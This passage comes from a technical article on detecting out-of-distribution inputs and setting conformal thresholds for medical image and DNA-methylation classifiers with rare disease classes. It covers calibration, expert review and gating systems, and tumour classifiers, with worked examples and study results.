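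That demonstration used a single group of normal data. To flag 10 images in a batch of 1,000 at the same limit, the procedure needs p-values of 0.002 or lower, which requires at least 499 calibration cases. A detector that tests each class separately would need at least 499 cases for every disease. The limit also applies to all flags together, so the mistaken flags could still all come from one rare disease.

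### One loose threshold can admit many outliers

Separate thresholds protect rare classes but can let many outliers through, because an outlier passes if the system fails to exclude even one class. Suppose a classifier has 26 known classes, and the test for each class fails to exclude it for 3% of outliers. If these failures are independent, 55% of outliers pass. Now suppose one rare class has a calibration image so strange that its test fails for 30% of outliers. The share that passes rises to 67%, although the other 25 thresholds haven't changed.

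Ding and colleagues measured a related price on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs that they sorted into 663 biological families. They again aimed for lists that contain the correct label 90% of the time. The average number of families on a list was:

| Average calibration images per family | Pooled threshold | Separate thresholds | Thresholds shared by similar families |
|---|---|---|---|
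| 10 | 3.1 | 469.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 364.0 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 148.7 | 3.7 |
| 75 | 3.2 | 55.3 | 3.8 |

At a 90% target, any family with fewer than nine calibration images appears on every list. The families vary greatly in size, which probably explains why lists with separate thresholds remain long even when the average family has 75 images. The experiment didn't include outliers, but a detector that flags an image only when its list is empty would flag nothing if any family is that small.

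The type of score also affects how many outliers the system accepts. If the developer uses one general score for every class, such as energy, the system rules out every class only when an image scores below the lowest of their thresholds. This is equivalent to using a single threshold, loose enough for the lowest-scoring class. Separate thresholds help only if each class has its own score, which measures how closely an image resembles that class. An outlier can then score higher than a typical dermatofibroma on one class's score and still fail the test for dermatofibroma, which uses a different score.

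A better score reduces the number of missed outliers without changing the guarantee. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, put several scores on a common scale by converting them to p-values, then combine them. The combined score outperformed the earlier detectors it built on in tests with everyday photographs. However, a combined score needs its own calibration because the p-values of different scores for the same image are rarely independent.

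### Borrowing calibration cases from other classes

Two diseases can share calibration cases and still keep separate names. Ding and colleagues do this with a method called clustered conformal prediction:

1. Set aside part of the calibration data for grouping the classes.
2. Summarise each class by several points in its score distribution, such as the median and the value that 90% of its scores don't exceed.
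3. Group classes with similar summaries.
4. Use the rest of the calibration data to set one threshold for each group.

On iNaturalist, this kept the lists short, as the last column of the table shows, and brought the classes closer to the 90% target. With an average of 50 calibration images per family, each family's share of lists containing the correct label differed from 90% by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 7.0 for the pooled threshold and 5.8 for separate thresholds.

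The guarantee now applies to the group as a whole. If the score distributions of any two classes in the group differ by at most ε, each class's error rate is at most α + ε. With α = 5% and ε = 10%, the system could wrongly exclude a class in up to 15% of its cases. Six images of a disease are too few to estimate ε reliably.

The method does not group the rarest classes, which have too few images for a reliable summary. It gives them the pooled threshold, the one most likely to fail for them. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes the same fallback. Average results can therefore improve while the diseases with the fewest images see no benefit.

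Medical knowledge could guide the grouping of classes when data are missing. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) explores using a hierarchy of classes for this, though doing so gives up the strict guarantee for each class. A dermatologist might group dermatofibroma with other harmless growths. But a network may give very different scores to medically similar diseases, and, as in a pooled set, the group's overall error rate can look acceptable because of a large class even when a small class has a high error rate.

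Ding and colleagues advise using a pooled threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 calibration cases, and shared thresholds at around 20 to 75 per class. Only when the rarest class has at least 100 cases do they recommend fully separate thresholds regardless of imbalance. These are rules of thumb from four photograph collections, but they suggest that few rare diseases will qualify for their own threshold.

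### Diseases with one labelled case or none

Some diseases have a single labelled image, and others will first appear after deployment. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that ordinary conformal lists can fail badly here, because a list made only of known labels can't contain a new one. One of their examples has 100 labelled cases, and half of all new inputs have previously unseen labels. A method that aims to include the correct label 90% of the time then does so at most 50% of the time.

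Their solution adds a "joker" to the list, a placeholder for any label missing from the data. To decide whether an input needs one, they compute a p-value for the possibility that its label is new:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{M_1+1}{n+1}$$

where *n* is the number of labelled cases and $M_1$ is the number of labels that appear exactly once. The formula resembles the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists can use to judge how likely the next animal is to belong to an undiscovered species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

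Suppose 1,000 labelled cases include 40 diseases that appear once each. The p-value is then 41/1,001, or 4.1%, for every new image. A refined version counts only the single cases that resemble the better-represented diseases at least as closely as the new image does. If there are seven, the p-value falls to 8/1,001, or 0.8%. With a 2% limit, the system would leave the joker off this image's list, but would include it for an image that looks stranger than most of the 40.

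Unlike the class-by-class tests, this test limits missed new diseases, but only as a share of all inputs. If new diseases make up 4% of inputs, a 2% limit lets the system omit the joker for half of them. With a 5% limit, it would never need to show the joker.

Xie and colleagues also divide scarce data differently. If a disease has only one image, that image always goes into training so the model can learn from it, and more common diseases supply the calibration cases. This would normally break exchangeability, so they weight the calibration cases to restore the overall guarantee. They acknowledge that, as a result, the list may contain the correct label less often for rare classes.

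In simulations with 2,000 labelled cases and a 90% target, standard lists fell below the target as new labels became more common, while the new method stayed at or above it. The new method also did better on labels that had appeared once or never. On photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with an 80% target and 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images, the new method met the target at every sample size, while standard lists fell short when there were few labelled images. Putting rare cases into training made the lists substantially shorter in both experiments.

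These results are encouraging for rare diseases, but the proof covers only the average over all inputs. The method splits its error allowance between naming known classes and detecting new ones. Xie and colleagues choose the split from the data. The proof doesn't strictly cover this choice, but the method met its target in their experiments.

They also assume that new labels come from the same stream of cases as the old ones. An undiagnosed skin disease at the same clinic meets this assumption, but the clinic would still need a separate check for invalid images, such as a photo of a carpet.

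### Outliers in the calibration set

Calibration labels can be wrong, and a single error can set the threshold for a small class. Suppose someone mislabels a carpet photograph as a dermatofibroma and adds it to 19 real ones. If the carpet photograph has the lowest dermatofibroma score of the 20, its score becomes the threshold at α = 5%. The system then excludes dermatofibroma only for images that score lower than the carpet photograph.

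Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive the general effect. With $n_0$ real cases and $n_1$ outliers in the calibration set, the rate of wrongful rejection is at most

$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

where *F* is the average share of those outliers that score at or above the threshold. Take 95 real cases and five outliers that score below all of them. The highest-scoring outlier sets the threshold, so *F* is 1/5, and the limit drops from 5% to about 1%. Fewer patients with the disease get a wrongful rejection, but many more outliers pass.

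If the mislabelled images score higher than most real cases, they can instead push the threshold up, and wrongful rejections can exceed the limit. Clear photographs of a different disease might do this if the network mistakes them for textbook examples of the rare one. Bashari and colleagues consider this less common in practice, and in their experiments on nine datasets, standard calibration wrongly rejected fewer real cases than the limit allowed.

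Deleting the lowest-scoring calibration images without checking them is a poor fix. If a developer removes the five lowest of 100 images and all five were real examples of the class, the average rate of wrongful exclusion rises from 5% to about 9%. For a rare disease, those five may be the only examples of an unusual form of it.

Bashari and colleagues instead have an expert label a small number of the most suspicious-looking cases, such as 50 images, and remove only the confirmed outliers. In their experiments, this improved outlier detection while keeping wrongful rejections within the limit. For a class with 20 calibration images, an expert can check them all.

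### When a new scanner or hospital changes the scores

If a system with separate thresholds moves to a hospital that sees more dermatofibromas, its guarantee for that class still holds as long as the dermatofibromas look the same as before, because the system compares them only with each other. With a pooled threshold, the guarantee can fail after such a move, as the earlier example of a specialist clinic showed.

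A new scanner is more serious because it can change how the disease looks to the network. The new image is then no longer interchangeable with the calibration images, and the ranking argument fails. Suppose a class's scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold wrongly excludes 5% of its cases on the old scanner. If the new one lowers every score but leaves the spread unchanged, the rate becomes:

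| Drop in scores, in standard deviations | Wrongful exclusions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |

A scanner that raises scores would reduce these errors but might let more outliers through. Scores can also change without new equipment. If one hospital supplies mostly early cases of a disease and another sees mostly late ones, the images differ even though the class label is the same. The guarantee covers the class as a whole, not the late cases separately.

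The direct remedy is to collect new calibration cases, which is slow for a rare disease. A hospital that sees five cases a year would need almost four years to collect 19. Weighted conformal methods, which Angelopoulos and colleagues cover in their textbook, can correct for some changes by giving some calibration cases more weight than others. But weighting can't help if none of the hospital's existing images resembles what the new scanner produces.

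Monitoring common diseases could provide an earlier warning. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe conformal martingales, which track p-values over time and accumulate evidence that their distribution has changed. A rare disease supplies too few p-values for this to work quickly, but with images of moles from the same scanner, the developer might detect the problem within days. The developer could then estimate how far the scores of common diseases have moved and shift the rare disease's threshold by the same amount. That seems better than keeping the old threshold, but it assumes that the scanner affects both kinds of image equally, and the guarantee no longer applies.

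## Second checks and expert review of doubtful inputs

If a dermatofibroma and a disease missing from the class list get the same score, no threshold can separate them, but a second source of information may, such as a dermatologist's opinion, a biopsy, or a model that uses a different part of the picture.

In the invented clinic from earlier sections, the 95% threshold rejects 60 of 100 rare-disease images and catches 80 of 200 outliers. Suppose a second check of the flagged images passes 80% of the rare cases and 10% of the outliers:

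| | Rare cases let through | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% threshold | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| 99% threshold | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| 95% threshold and a second check | 88 of 100 | 128 of 200 |

The second check recovers more rare cases than the looser threshold and misses fewer outliers. If the detector lets through a share *r* of a class and the second check passes a share *q* of the rest, the total share let through is

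$$r+(1-r)\,q$$

The same formula applies to outliers. The check helps only if *q* is much higher for rare cases than for outliers, so the check has to respond to something that the first score misses. A second score computed from the same features may make the same mistakes as the first.

### How CHILD uses a small number of reviews

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, describe a system that asks physicians about at most 5% of incoming images and uses their answers to adjust the scores of later ones. It works on top of an existing detector and doesn't retrain any model.

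The system keeps a record of all scores so far and uses it to calculate a running threshold. It does this with Otsu's method, which tries every way of cutting the scores into a low and a high group and picks the cut that maximises

$$w_0\,w_1\,(m_0-m_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of images in the two groups and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their average scores. Say this puts the threshold at 0.52.

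The system then sets a query interval, the range of scores for which it can ask a physician to review an image. The interval starts at the running threshold and extends upwards by the difference between the lowest score on record and the score that 1% of images fall below. If the threshold is 0.52 and those two scores are 0.10 and 0.25, the interval runs from 0.52 to 0.67. When an image's score falls inside the interval and the budget allows, a physician gives a diagnosis or says whether the image is within the system's intended use. The system then saves the image's features in one of two stores, for known classes or for outliers.

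For each new image, the system finds the most similar image in each store. Let *a* be the similarity to the closest reviewed known-class image and *b* the similarity to the closest reviewed outlier. The adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{new}}=S+0.08\,\big[(a-b)+H\big]$$

*H* is zero if *a* and *b* are both below 0.8. Otherwise, it is +1 if the known-class image is closer and −1 if the outlier is closer. Suppose two images have an original score of 0.50. The first has a similarity of 0.9 to a reviewed dermatofibroma and 0.6 to the nearest outlier, while the second has similarities of 0.6 and 0.9. Their scores become 0.60 and 0.40, so a threshold can separate them.

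The large jump from *H* can also do harm. An image loses 0.08 from its score if its similarity is 0.85 to the known-class examples and 0.86 to the reviewed outliers, and it gains 0.08 if those values are swapped. One reviewed outlier that closely resembles a rare disease could therefore lower the scores of many later cases of that disease, especially if the known-class store contains few examples of it.

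Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on four medical image collections. The table shows its effect on OODD, an existing detector that adapts to incoming images:

| | FPR95, OODD | FPR95, with CHILD | AUROC, OODD | AUROC, with CHILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (four ISIC 2019 classes known) | 85.37% | 67.74% | 71.36% | 82.07% |
| Skin conditions (40 known, 158 outliers) | 75.72% | 73.73% | 74.87% | 76.20% |
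| Bowel tissue | 51.31% | 22.36% | 83.73% | 93.99% |
| Breast tissue | 78.13% | 77.24% | 72.19% | 75.14% |
| Average | 72.63% | 60.26% | 75.53% | 81.85% |

The average improvement is large for so few reviews, but about 94% of the reduction in FPR95 comes from the skin lesion and bowel tissue collections. On the other two, FPR95 falls by two points or less.

The experiments used the benchmark's labels in place of a physician's answers, so every review was instant and agreed with the label used for scoring. Real reviewers would sometimes be wrong, and a wrong answer would stay in the store and affect later scores.

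Which images were reviewed also mattered less than whether any were reviewed. When Ye and colleagues picked images at random and kept the full score adjustment, average FPR95 was 62.52%, about two points worse than with the query interval. On bowel tissue, random selection did better than the query interval, with an FPR95 of 17.89% against 22.36%.

Otsu's method may also work less well in a clinic that receives few outliers. Suppose 60% of images score 0.9, 38% score 0.6, and 2%, all outliers, score 0.3. The formula gives 0.005 for a cut below 0.6 and 0.024 for a cut above it. The running threshold would therefore separate easy known images from difficult ones, and physicians would review images near the wrong boundary.

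### Reviewing the rejected images

CHILD's query interval lies entirely above the running threshold, so physicians review only images that the detector would accept. Ye and colleagues placed it there because they consider a missed outlier the most serious error. A rare case that scores below the threshold never reaches a physician, though it can benefit indirectly if a physician has already reviewed a similar case that scored higher.

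The skin-lesion test could have checked this, because its four known classes include dermatofibroma and vascular lesions. But the paper reports only averages over all known images, not retention for each class. Ye and colleagues compared reviewing images above the threshold, below it and on both sides, and found that reviewing those above it gave stronger and more stable results. Moles and melanomas dominate the averages, so the comparison can't show which side is better for dermatofibroma.

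In the invented clinic, a 5% budget pays for 510 reviews of 10,200 images. Here is roughly what experts would find with the 95% threshold if they chose images at random from either side:

| | Rare cases found | Outliers found |
|---|---|---|
| 510 of the 580 rejected images | 53 | 70 |
| 510 of the 9,620 accepted images | 2 | 6 |

Images just above the threshold would probably contain more of both than randomly chosen accepted images. Reviewing rejected images still looks far better for the rare disease. The patients get a diagnosis, and the known-class store gains about 53 examples that can raise the scores of later cases. But the 120 missed outliers stay among the accepted images, where nobody looks for them.

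The classifier's top prediction can greatly shorten this review. In an earlier example, the top prediction was the rare disease for 70 flagged images, and 40 of them showed it. Checking those 70 images at three minutes each takes a dermatologist three and a half hours. The clinic recovers the 40 rare cases and avoids giving the other 30 patients a false report of the disease.

### Thresholds set from expert feedback

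CHILD has no guarantee about errors. An earlier method, from *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), uses expert reviews to keep the share of missed outliers below a limit such as 5%.

At first, the threshold is so high that the system flags every input, and experts label them all. As outliers accumulate, the system estimates how many would pass at each lower threshold. Experts continue to label every flagged input, and they also label a random 20% of accepted ones. Each outlier in that random sample counts as five, because experts check only one in five accepted inputs. For example, if experts find 90 outliers among the flagged inputs and two in the sample, the system estimates that it missed 10 of 100 outliers, or 10%.

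The system then adds a safety margin to the estimate and picks the lowest threshold at which the total stays within the limit. The margin shrinks as experts find more outliers. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the limit holds at all times after an initial period, as long as the kinds of outlier don't change.

In simulations with a 5% limit, the waiting times were long:

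| Outliers among inputs | Inputs before the first usable threshold | Inputs until missed outliers were within one point of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 93,011 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 53,971 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 50,748 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 40,240 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives about 354 outliers in every row, so the wait depends on how long it takes to collect that many. In the invented clinic, where outliers are about 2% of images, experts would first have to label some 18,000 images, which would take 900 hours at three minutes each. The simulations used a smaller safety margin than the proof requires, so a clinic that wanted the proven guarantee would wait longer.

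This guarantee is the reverse of the conformal one in the previous section. It limits missed outliers but not wrongful rejections, for rare classes or any others. But an expert sees every flagged input, so a wrongly rejected rare case still gets a diagnosis. Reviewing the wrongful rejections could take a lot of the expert's time. If rare cases and outliers have similar scores, a threshold that catches 95% of outliers will send most of the rare cases to the expert, along with many common ones.

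A better score would reduce that workload. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) use the outliers that experts find to train a small network that produces a new score. They then set a safe threshold for it in the same way. In tests on everyday photographs that started from the energy score, they report that final retention was more than 40% higher than with threshold updates alone, with missed outliers below 5%.

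The proof for ASAT covers a version that estimates errors only from inputs received after the current score was trained. The experiments used all past inputs and a smaller margin, so they don't test the version that the proof covers. When the outliers changed to a kind that was harder to detect, the share that passed exceeded the limit for a time. Yamada and colleagues also assume that experts make no mistakes.

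The way ASAT chooses a new score is a concern for rare classes because it is based on high overall retention across a fixed set of known-class images. Rejecting cases of a rare disease would barely lower that figure, so the network could learn to do so. Experts would then keep seeing these cases, but the classifier would rarely label one. A developer could prevent this by requiring a minimum retention for each class before accepting a new score.

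### A model trained on the first model's mistakes

When experts don't have time for so many reviews, a second model can do some of the checking. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes one such model, RF-Deep, for software that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. The software typically outlines something even when the scan shows a different disease, and RF-Deep examines these false tumours.

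For each scan, RF-Deep places four boxes around the region that the software marked as tumour and collects the features that the software's network computed there. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then estimates the probability that each box comes from an outlier, and the scan's result is the average over its boxes. The forest learns from labelled examples of both lung-cancer scans and outlier scans. With only 20 scans of each kind, average AUROC was above 90% and average FPR95 was below 30%.

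The full results compare RF-Deep with Mahalanobis distance on the same network's features. The distance score had no outlier examples to learn from:

| Outliers | AUROC, RF-Deep | FPR95, RF-Deep | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lung | 95.8% | 15.2% | 87.3% | 45.1% |
| Chest scans without COVID-19 | 93.3% | 25.5% | 84.5% | 58.5% |
| Kidney cancer | 100.0% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
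| Healthy pancreas | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 2.8% |
| COVID-19, not in training | 94.7% | 25.9% | 71.2% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer, not in training | 97.3% | 9.8% | 96.4% | 9.8% |

Training on mistakes helps with near outliers, and for COVID-19 the benefit extended to a disease that was not in the forest's training data. Detection was much harder when the software marked only a small region. In those cases, the version meant for general use missed 69% of the scans with blood clots and 54% of the chest scans without COVID-19.

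RF-Deep could also reject valid but unfamiliar scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained it without scans from one group of reconstruction kernels, the settings that turn raw scanner data into an image. It then flagged about 43% of the lung-cancer scans made with those kernels. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan attribute this to other ways in which those scans differed. Whatever the cause, RF-Deep flagged many scans from a class it was trained on, and it might do the same to scans of a rare tumour type. The paper doesn't report what share of each tumour type RF-Deep accepted.

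### The pressure-ulcer gate

Han, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging*, count the true cases that a second model loses. They studied a phone app, used at a South Korean hospital, in which one model finds possible pressure ulcers in a photograph and another assigns each a stage from 1 to 4. The staging model has no option for "not an ulcer", so it also assigns a stage to healthy skin that the first model marks.

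The researchers placed a yes-or-no classifier, or gate, between the two models. For its training, they ran an ulcer detector on ordinary photographs of skin and red or round objects such as tomatoes and lipstick, and saved what it wrongly marked. The gate learned to reject these false finds and to accept real ulcers. At the app's existing threshold, it had the following effect:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
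|---|---|---|
| Normal skin images given a stage | 269 of 1,138 | 54 of 1,138 |
| Detected ulcers kept | 107 of 107 | 106 of 107 |
| All ulcers found | 107 of 110 | 106 of 110 |

Raising the first model's threshold instead worked much worse. In a larger set of ulcer images, a stricter threshold cut the number of normal images assigned a stage from 269 to 141, but it also lost 26 of the 280 ulcers the model had found. The gate removed more errors and lost fewer real cases because it had learned to recognize false positives.

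The loss of one ulcer in 107 may be an underestimate, because the first model had already been trained on all the ulcer photographs. In an earlier version of the test set, the gate rejected two of 131 ulcers, one at stage 1 and one at stage 3. Their gate scores were 0.054 and 0.072, far below the threshold of 0.70, so a rule that sends only borderline cases to a nurse would have missed both. The app doesn't show rejected regions to anyone, so nobody can correct a wrong rejection. Han and colleagues suggest keeping these regions visible for a clinician to inspect, but they haven't tested this.

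The gate also passed 122 of 147 wounds in photographs of diabetic feet, though none were pressure ulcers. It had learned to distinguish wounds from background, so these near outliers still received a pressure-ulcer stage. A separate gate may not be necessary. Retraining the first model with the false detections reduced the number of normal images given a stage from 268 to 62, and the retrained model found 106 of 110 ulcers.

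A gate of this kind can't recover a case that the first model rejects. If the first detector keeps 40% of a rare disease and the gate passes 99% of what it receives, retention falls to 39.6%. In the example at the start of this section, the second check raised retention to 88% because it examined the rejected images. To recover rare cases, a developer could train a second model to check the detector's rejections, using rare cases that it wrongly rejected and outliers that it correctly caught. For a disease with thirty images, there may be too few wrongly rejected cases to learn from.

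### Moving unusual biopsies up the queue

A low score can also be a reason to look at a case sooner. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*. The ten most common findings make up about 90% of their cases, and 56 other diseases, including many cancers, make up the rest.

Researchers trained a network to distinguish tissue with common findings from tissue of other organs, such as the prostate and liver. The training data included no examples of the 56 less common diseases. The network scores small patches of each slide, and the slide's score is the average of its most unusual 10% of patches. Of the study's 5,423 slides, 2,901 came from other tissue types and served as training outliers. AUROC for separating the less common diseases from common findings was 95.0% for the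 stomach and 91.0% for the colon. On slides from a second hospital with a different scanner, it was 94.5% for the stomach and 85.9% for the colon.

Dippel and colleagues also calculated how many cases a laboratory could set aside as free of unusual disease:

| Share of unusual cases caught | Stomach cases set aside | Colon cases set aside | Colon, leaving out two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
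| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The two conditions in the last column are pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration, and intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that usually needs special stains. The network often classed both as normal. Leaving out the discolouration seems reasonable, but a patient with the infection would still want it found.

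In *AI in medicine*, LMU's announcement about the study, researcher Frederick Klauschen says that AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases. That fits the 100% row for the stomach, but it fits the colon only if the two conditions are excluded. Catching 100% of the unusual cases in a test set doesn't guarantee catching the next one. If the threshold is set at the most normal-looking of 100 unusual slides, a new unusual slide has about a 1% chance of looking even more normal and being missed, by the ranking argument in the previous section.

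### Prioritising and rejecting with the same number of reviews

The biopsy system can use its score either to move unusual slides to the front of the queue or to remove ordinary-looking ones from it. A skin clinic has a related choice. It can withhold the classifier's label for low-scoring images, or it can keep every label and have an expert review the lowest-scoring images first.

Suppose the expert in the invented clinic always gives the right diagnosis, and the classifier correctly names 80% of the rare cases that the expert doesn't see. The clinic can afford either 580 or 140 reviews, and starts with the lowest scores under both policies:

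| | Rare cases correctly diagnosed | Outliers given a disease name |
|---|---|---|
| 580 reviews, rejecting at the 95% threshold | 92 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| 580 reviews, prioritising | 92 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| 140 reviews, rejecting at the 95% threshold | 52 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| 140 reviews, prioritising | 84 of 100 | 160 of 200 |

With 580 reviews, the policies give the same result because the expert reads the same images that the detector would flag. With 140, the rejecting system withholds labels from 440 images that nobody reviews, 40 of which show the rare disease. The prioritising system keeps those labels and gets 32 of the 40 rare cases right, but it also gives a disease name to 40 more outliers. If the classifier named half of those rare cases correctly, the prioritising system would still diagnose 72 rare cases, compared with 52 for the rejecting system.

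Prioritising is therefore the better choice for the rare disease when experts are short of time, unless the false labels it adds do more harm than missing the correct ones would.

If a pathology laboratory uses software only to prioritise slides, pathologists still read every slide eventually. A colon biopsy with spirochaetosis might go to the back of the queue because it looks ordinary, which would delay the patient's treatment. If the software could sign out ordinary-looking slides by itself, a pathologist might never see that biopsy.

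## Tumour typing, rare-disease ranking and other classifiers outside imaging

Classifiers that don't use images also have to leave some inputs unlabelled. Pathologists routinely use a classifier to identify brain tumours from their DNA, and it finds no match for a sizeable minority of tumours.

### How the brain-tumour classifier works

DNA methylation is a pattern of small chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. In a tumour, the pattern depends on the type of cell the tumour grew from and on later changes in the cancer. Capper, Jones and colleagues used these patterns to train a classifier with 82 tumour classes and nine classes of non-tumour tissue in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (2018). The training set has 2,801 samples, with at least eight in every class. The researchers saw signs of several additional rare tumour types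 but left them out because each had too few cases.

The classifier is a random forest of 10,000 decision trees, each of which votes for one class. Every tree trains on eight samples from each class, so common tumours don't outnumber rare ones. A second model converts the vote shares into calibrated scores, which are estimated probabilities that add up to one over the 91 classes.

A tumour counts as a match if its highest score is at least 0.9. Closely related classes form a family, whose score is the sum of its members' scores. Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018), in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, give the example of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, whose best class scores only 0.60. The other classes in the family add 0.33, so the family score is 0.93 and the tumour matches. When two known diseases look alike, the largest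 softmax share drops, which can lead to a wrongful rejection. Using the family score avoids some of these rejections.

### Where the cutoff of 0.9 comes from

Capper, Jones and colleagues chose the cutoff by scoring each reference sample with a forest that had not trained on it, then checking how well different cutoffs separated correct predictions from wrong ones. A cutoff of 0.836 let through 93.4% of the correct predictions and stopped 93.8% of the wrong ones. A cutoff of 0.958 stopped every wrong prediction but let through only 82.7% of the correct ones. They settled on 0.9, partly because everyday samples tend to score lower than the carefully selected reference samples.

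Every sample in this analysis belonged to one of the 91 classes. The cutoff therefore works like Chow's rule and limits confusion between known classes. The analysis can't show how often a tumour of an unknown type would score above 0.9.

The right cutoff also depends on the laboratory method. *Rapid DNA methylation-based classification of pediatric brain tumors from ultrasonic aspirate specimens* (2024) describes a neural network trained on the same reference samples but used with nanopore sequencing, a different way of reading DNA. Its cutoff is 0.2. Fifteen of 19 tumours passed, and the network classified all 15 correctly.

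### What happened to the unmatched tumours

Capper, Jones and colleagues ran the classifier alongside standard diagnosis on 1,104 tumours, including many rare and difficult ones referred by other hospitals. It matched 977 of them (88%) to a tumour class. In 139 of those, the class disagreed with the pathologists' diagnosis, and the pathologists changed their diagnosis in 129 cases after further tests.

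The other 127 tumours (12%) had no match. On a map that places similar methylation patterns close together, they often lay at the edge of a known class or away from all of them, and many lay next to each other. Two of them, both from girls, had extra copies of the same stretch of chromosome 6, which no other tumour in the study had. The researchers think these two probably belong to a new tumour type, in which case "no match" was the correct answer for both.

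But many unmatched tumours belong to known classes. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, studied 1,481 patients at a Hamburg hospital and divided them by score. The last two columns cover only patients with glioblastoma:

| Highest score | Patients | Median days until further treatment | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
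| 0.84 or higher | 1,221 | 29 | 16 months |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | 191 | 28 | 18 months |
| Below 0.3 | 69 | 38.5 | 12 months |

Of the 69 tumours with scores below 0.3, 22 were wrongly rejected glioblastomas, a common cancer for which the classifier has several classes. Samples in the lowest-scoring group contained less tumour tissue and more often came from patients who had already had radiotherapy, so the condition of the samples probably caused many of the low scores.

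Doctors took a median of 17 days to decide on treatment for patients in the lowest group, compared with 9 days for the middle group. The missing match may have contributed to this delay, but the study can't show that it shortened anyone's life. Five of the 22 glioblastomas had returned after earlier treatment, which itself suggests a poor prognosis.

Adding classes recovers only some of these cases. A newer version of the classifier assigned 46 of the 69 tumours to a class, but only six scored above 0.84. The reference data have grown a lot since 2018. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* (2022) reports an update with 184 classes, and *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis* (2025) describes a current reference set with many thousands more tumours.

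Still, *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* (2025) reports that 135 of 163 children's tumours (83%) scored at least 0.9 with version 12.8. That figure excludes 19 tumours that the classifier labelled as non-tumour tissue. Including them lowers the share with a confident tumour label to 74%.

### How pathologists use a low score

Capper, Stichel and colleagues generally still accept scores between 0.84 and 0.9 if no other evidence contradicts the match, and they disregard scores below 0.5. They use scores between 0.5 and 0.84 as a hint about which test to run next. For example, if a tumour scored 0.75 for pleomorphic xanthoastrocytoma, a rare brain tumour, they would check the *BRAF* gene for a mutation. *SNUH methylation classifier for CNS tumors* (2025) likewise combines the classifier's result with microscope findings, gene sequencing and clinical information.

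This approach can recover rare subtypes of a known class. One group of medulloblastomas, brain cancers seen mostly in children, includes a few tumours with an unusual *IDH1* mutation. Capper, Stichel and colleagues expect these to score only about 0.4 to 0.7, and testing for the mutation can explain the low score.

They also disregard some matches that pass the cutoff. Scar-like tissue near a tumour can score above 0.9 for a class of tumours that normally occur in infants, so they disregard that match if the patient's age or the tumour's location doesn't fit.

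### A separate outlier detector for tumour DNA

*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (Alom, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that the cutoff misses outliers. The researchers collected 33 clinical samples that a deployed classifier had misclassified, all from tumours outside its training data. Fourteen had a class probability above 0.9. They chose these samples because the classifier had failed on them, so the figure doesn't measure how often such errors happen in practice.

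Their detector uses a neural network to reduce each sample to 500 features. For each known tumour type, it finds the main direction in which the type's feature vectors point. A new sample counts as an outlier if its vector doesn't line up with any of them. This method may cope better with small classes than Mahalanobis distance does, because a direction consists of only 500 numbers, while a covariance matrix for 500 features has 125,250 distinct entries.

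The researchers tested the detector on the 2018 brain-tumour data and a set of sarcomas, which are cancers of bone and soft tissue. Each set in turn provided the outliers for a model trained on the other:

| Known classes | Outliers | AUROC | Known samples wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 sarcoma classes | Brain tumours | 97.6% | 6.9% |
| 91 brain-tumour classes | Sarcomas | 95.7% | 13.4% |

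The paper treats outliers as positive, so the false positive rate in the last column is the share of known samples wrongly flagged as outliers. In the sarcoma test, this rate was 47.3% for Mahalanobis distance but only 7.8% for nearest-neighbour distance, so a simpler method may provide most of the benefit. For the 33 clinical samples, the detector's average AUROC was 97.6%, which suggests that it can detect outliers that the 0.9 cutoff misses.

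The test can't show which rare tumours the detector would lose, because its 129 sarcomas cover 65 classes, about two per class. A 6.9% loss would be about nine samples, which could be scattered across many classes or include every test sample from four of them. Brain tumours are also probably easier to distinguish from sarcomas than a new type of sarcoma would be.

### A ceiling on accuracy among answered cases

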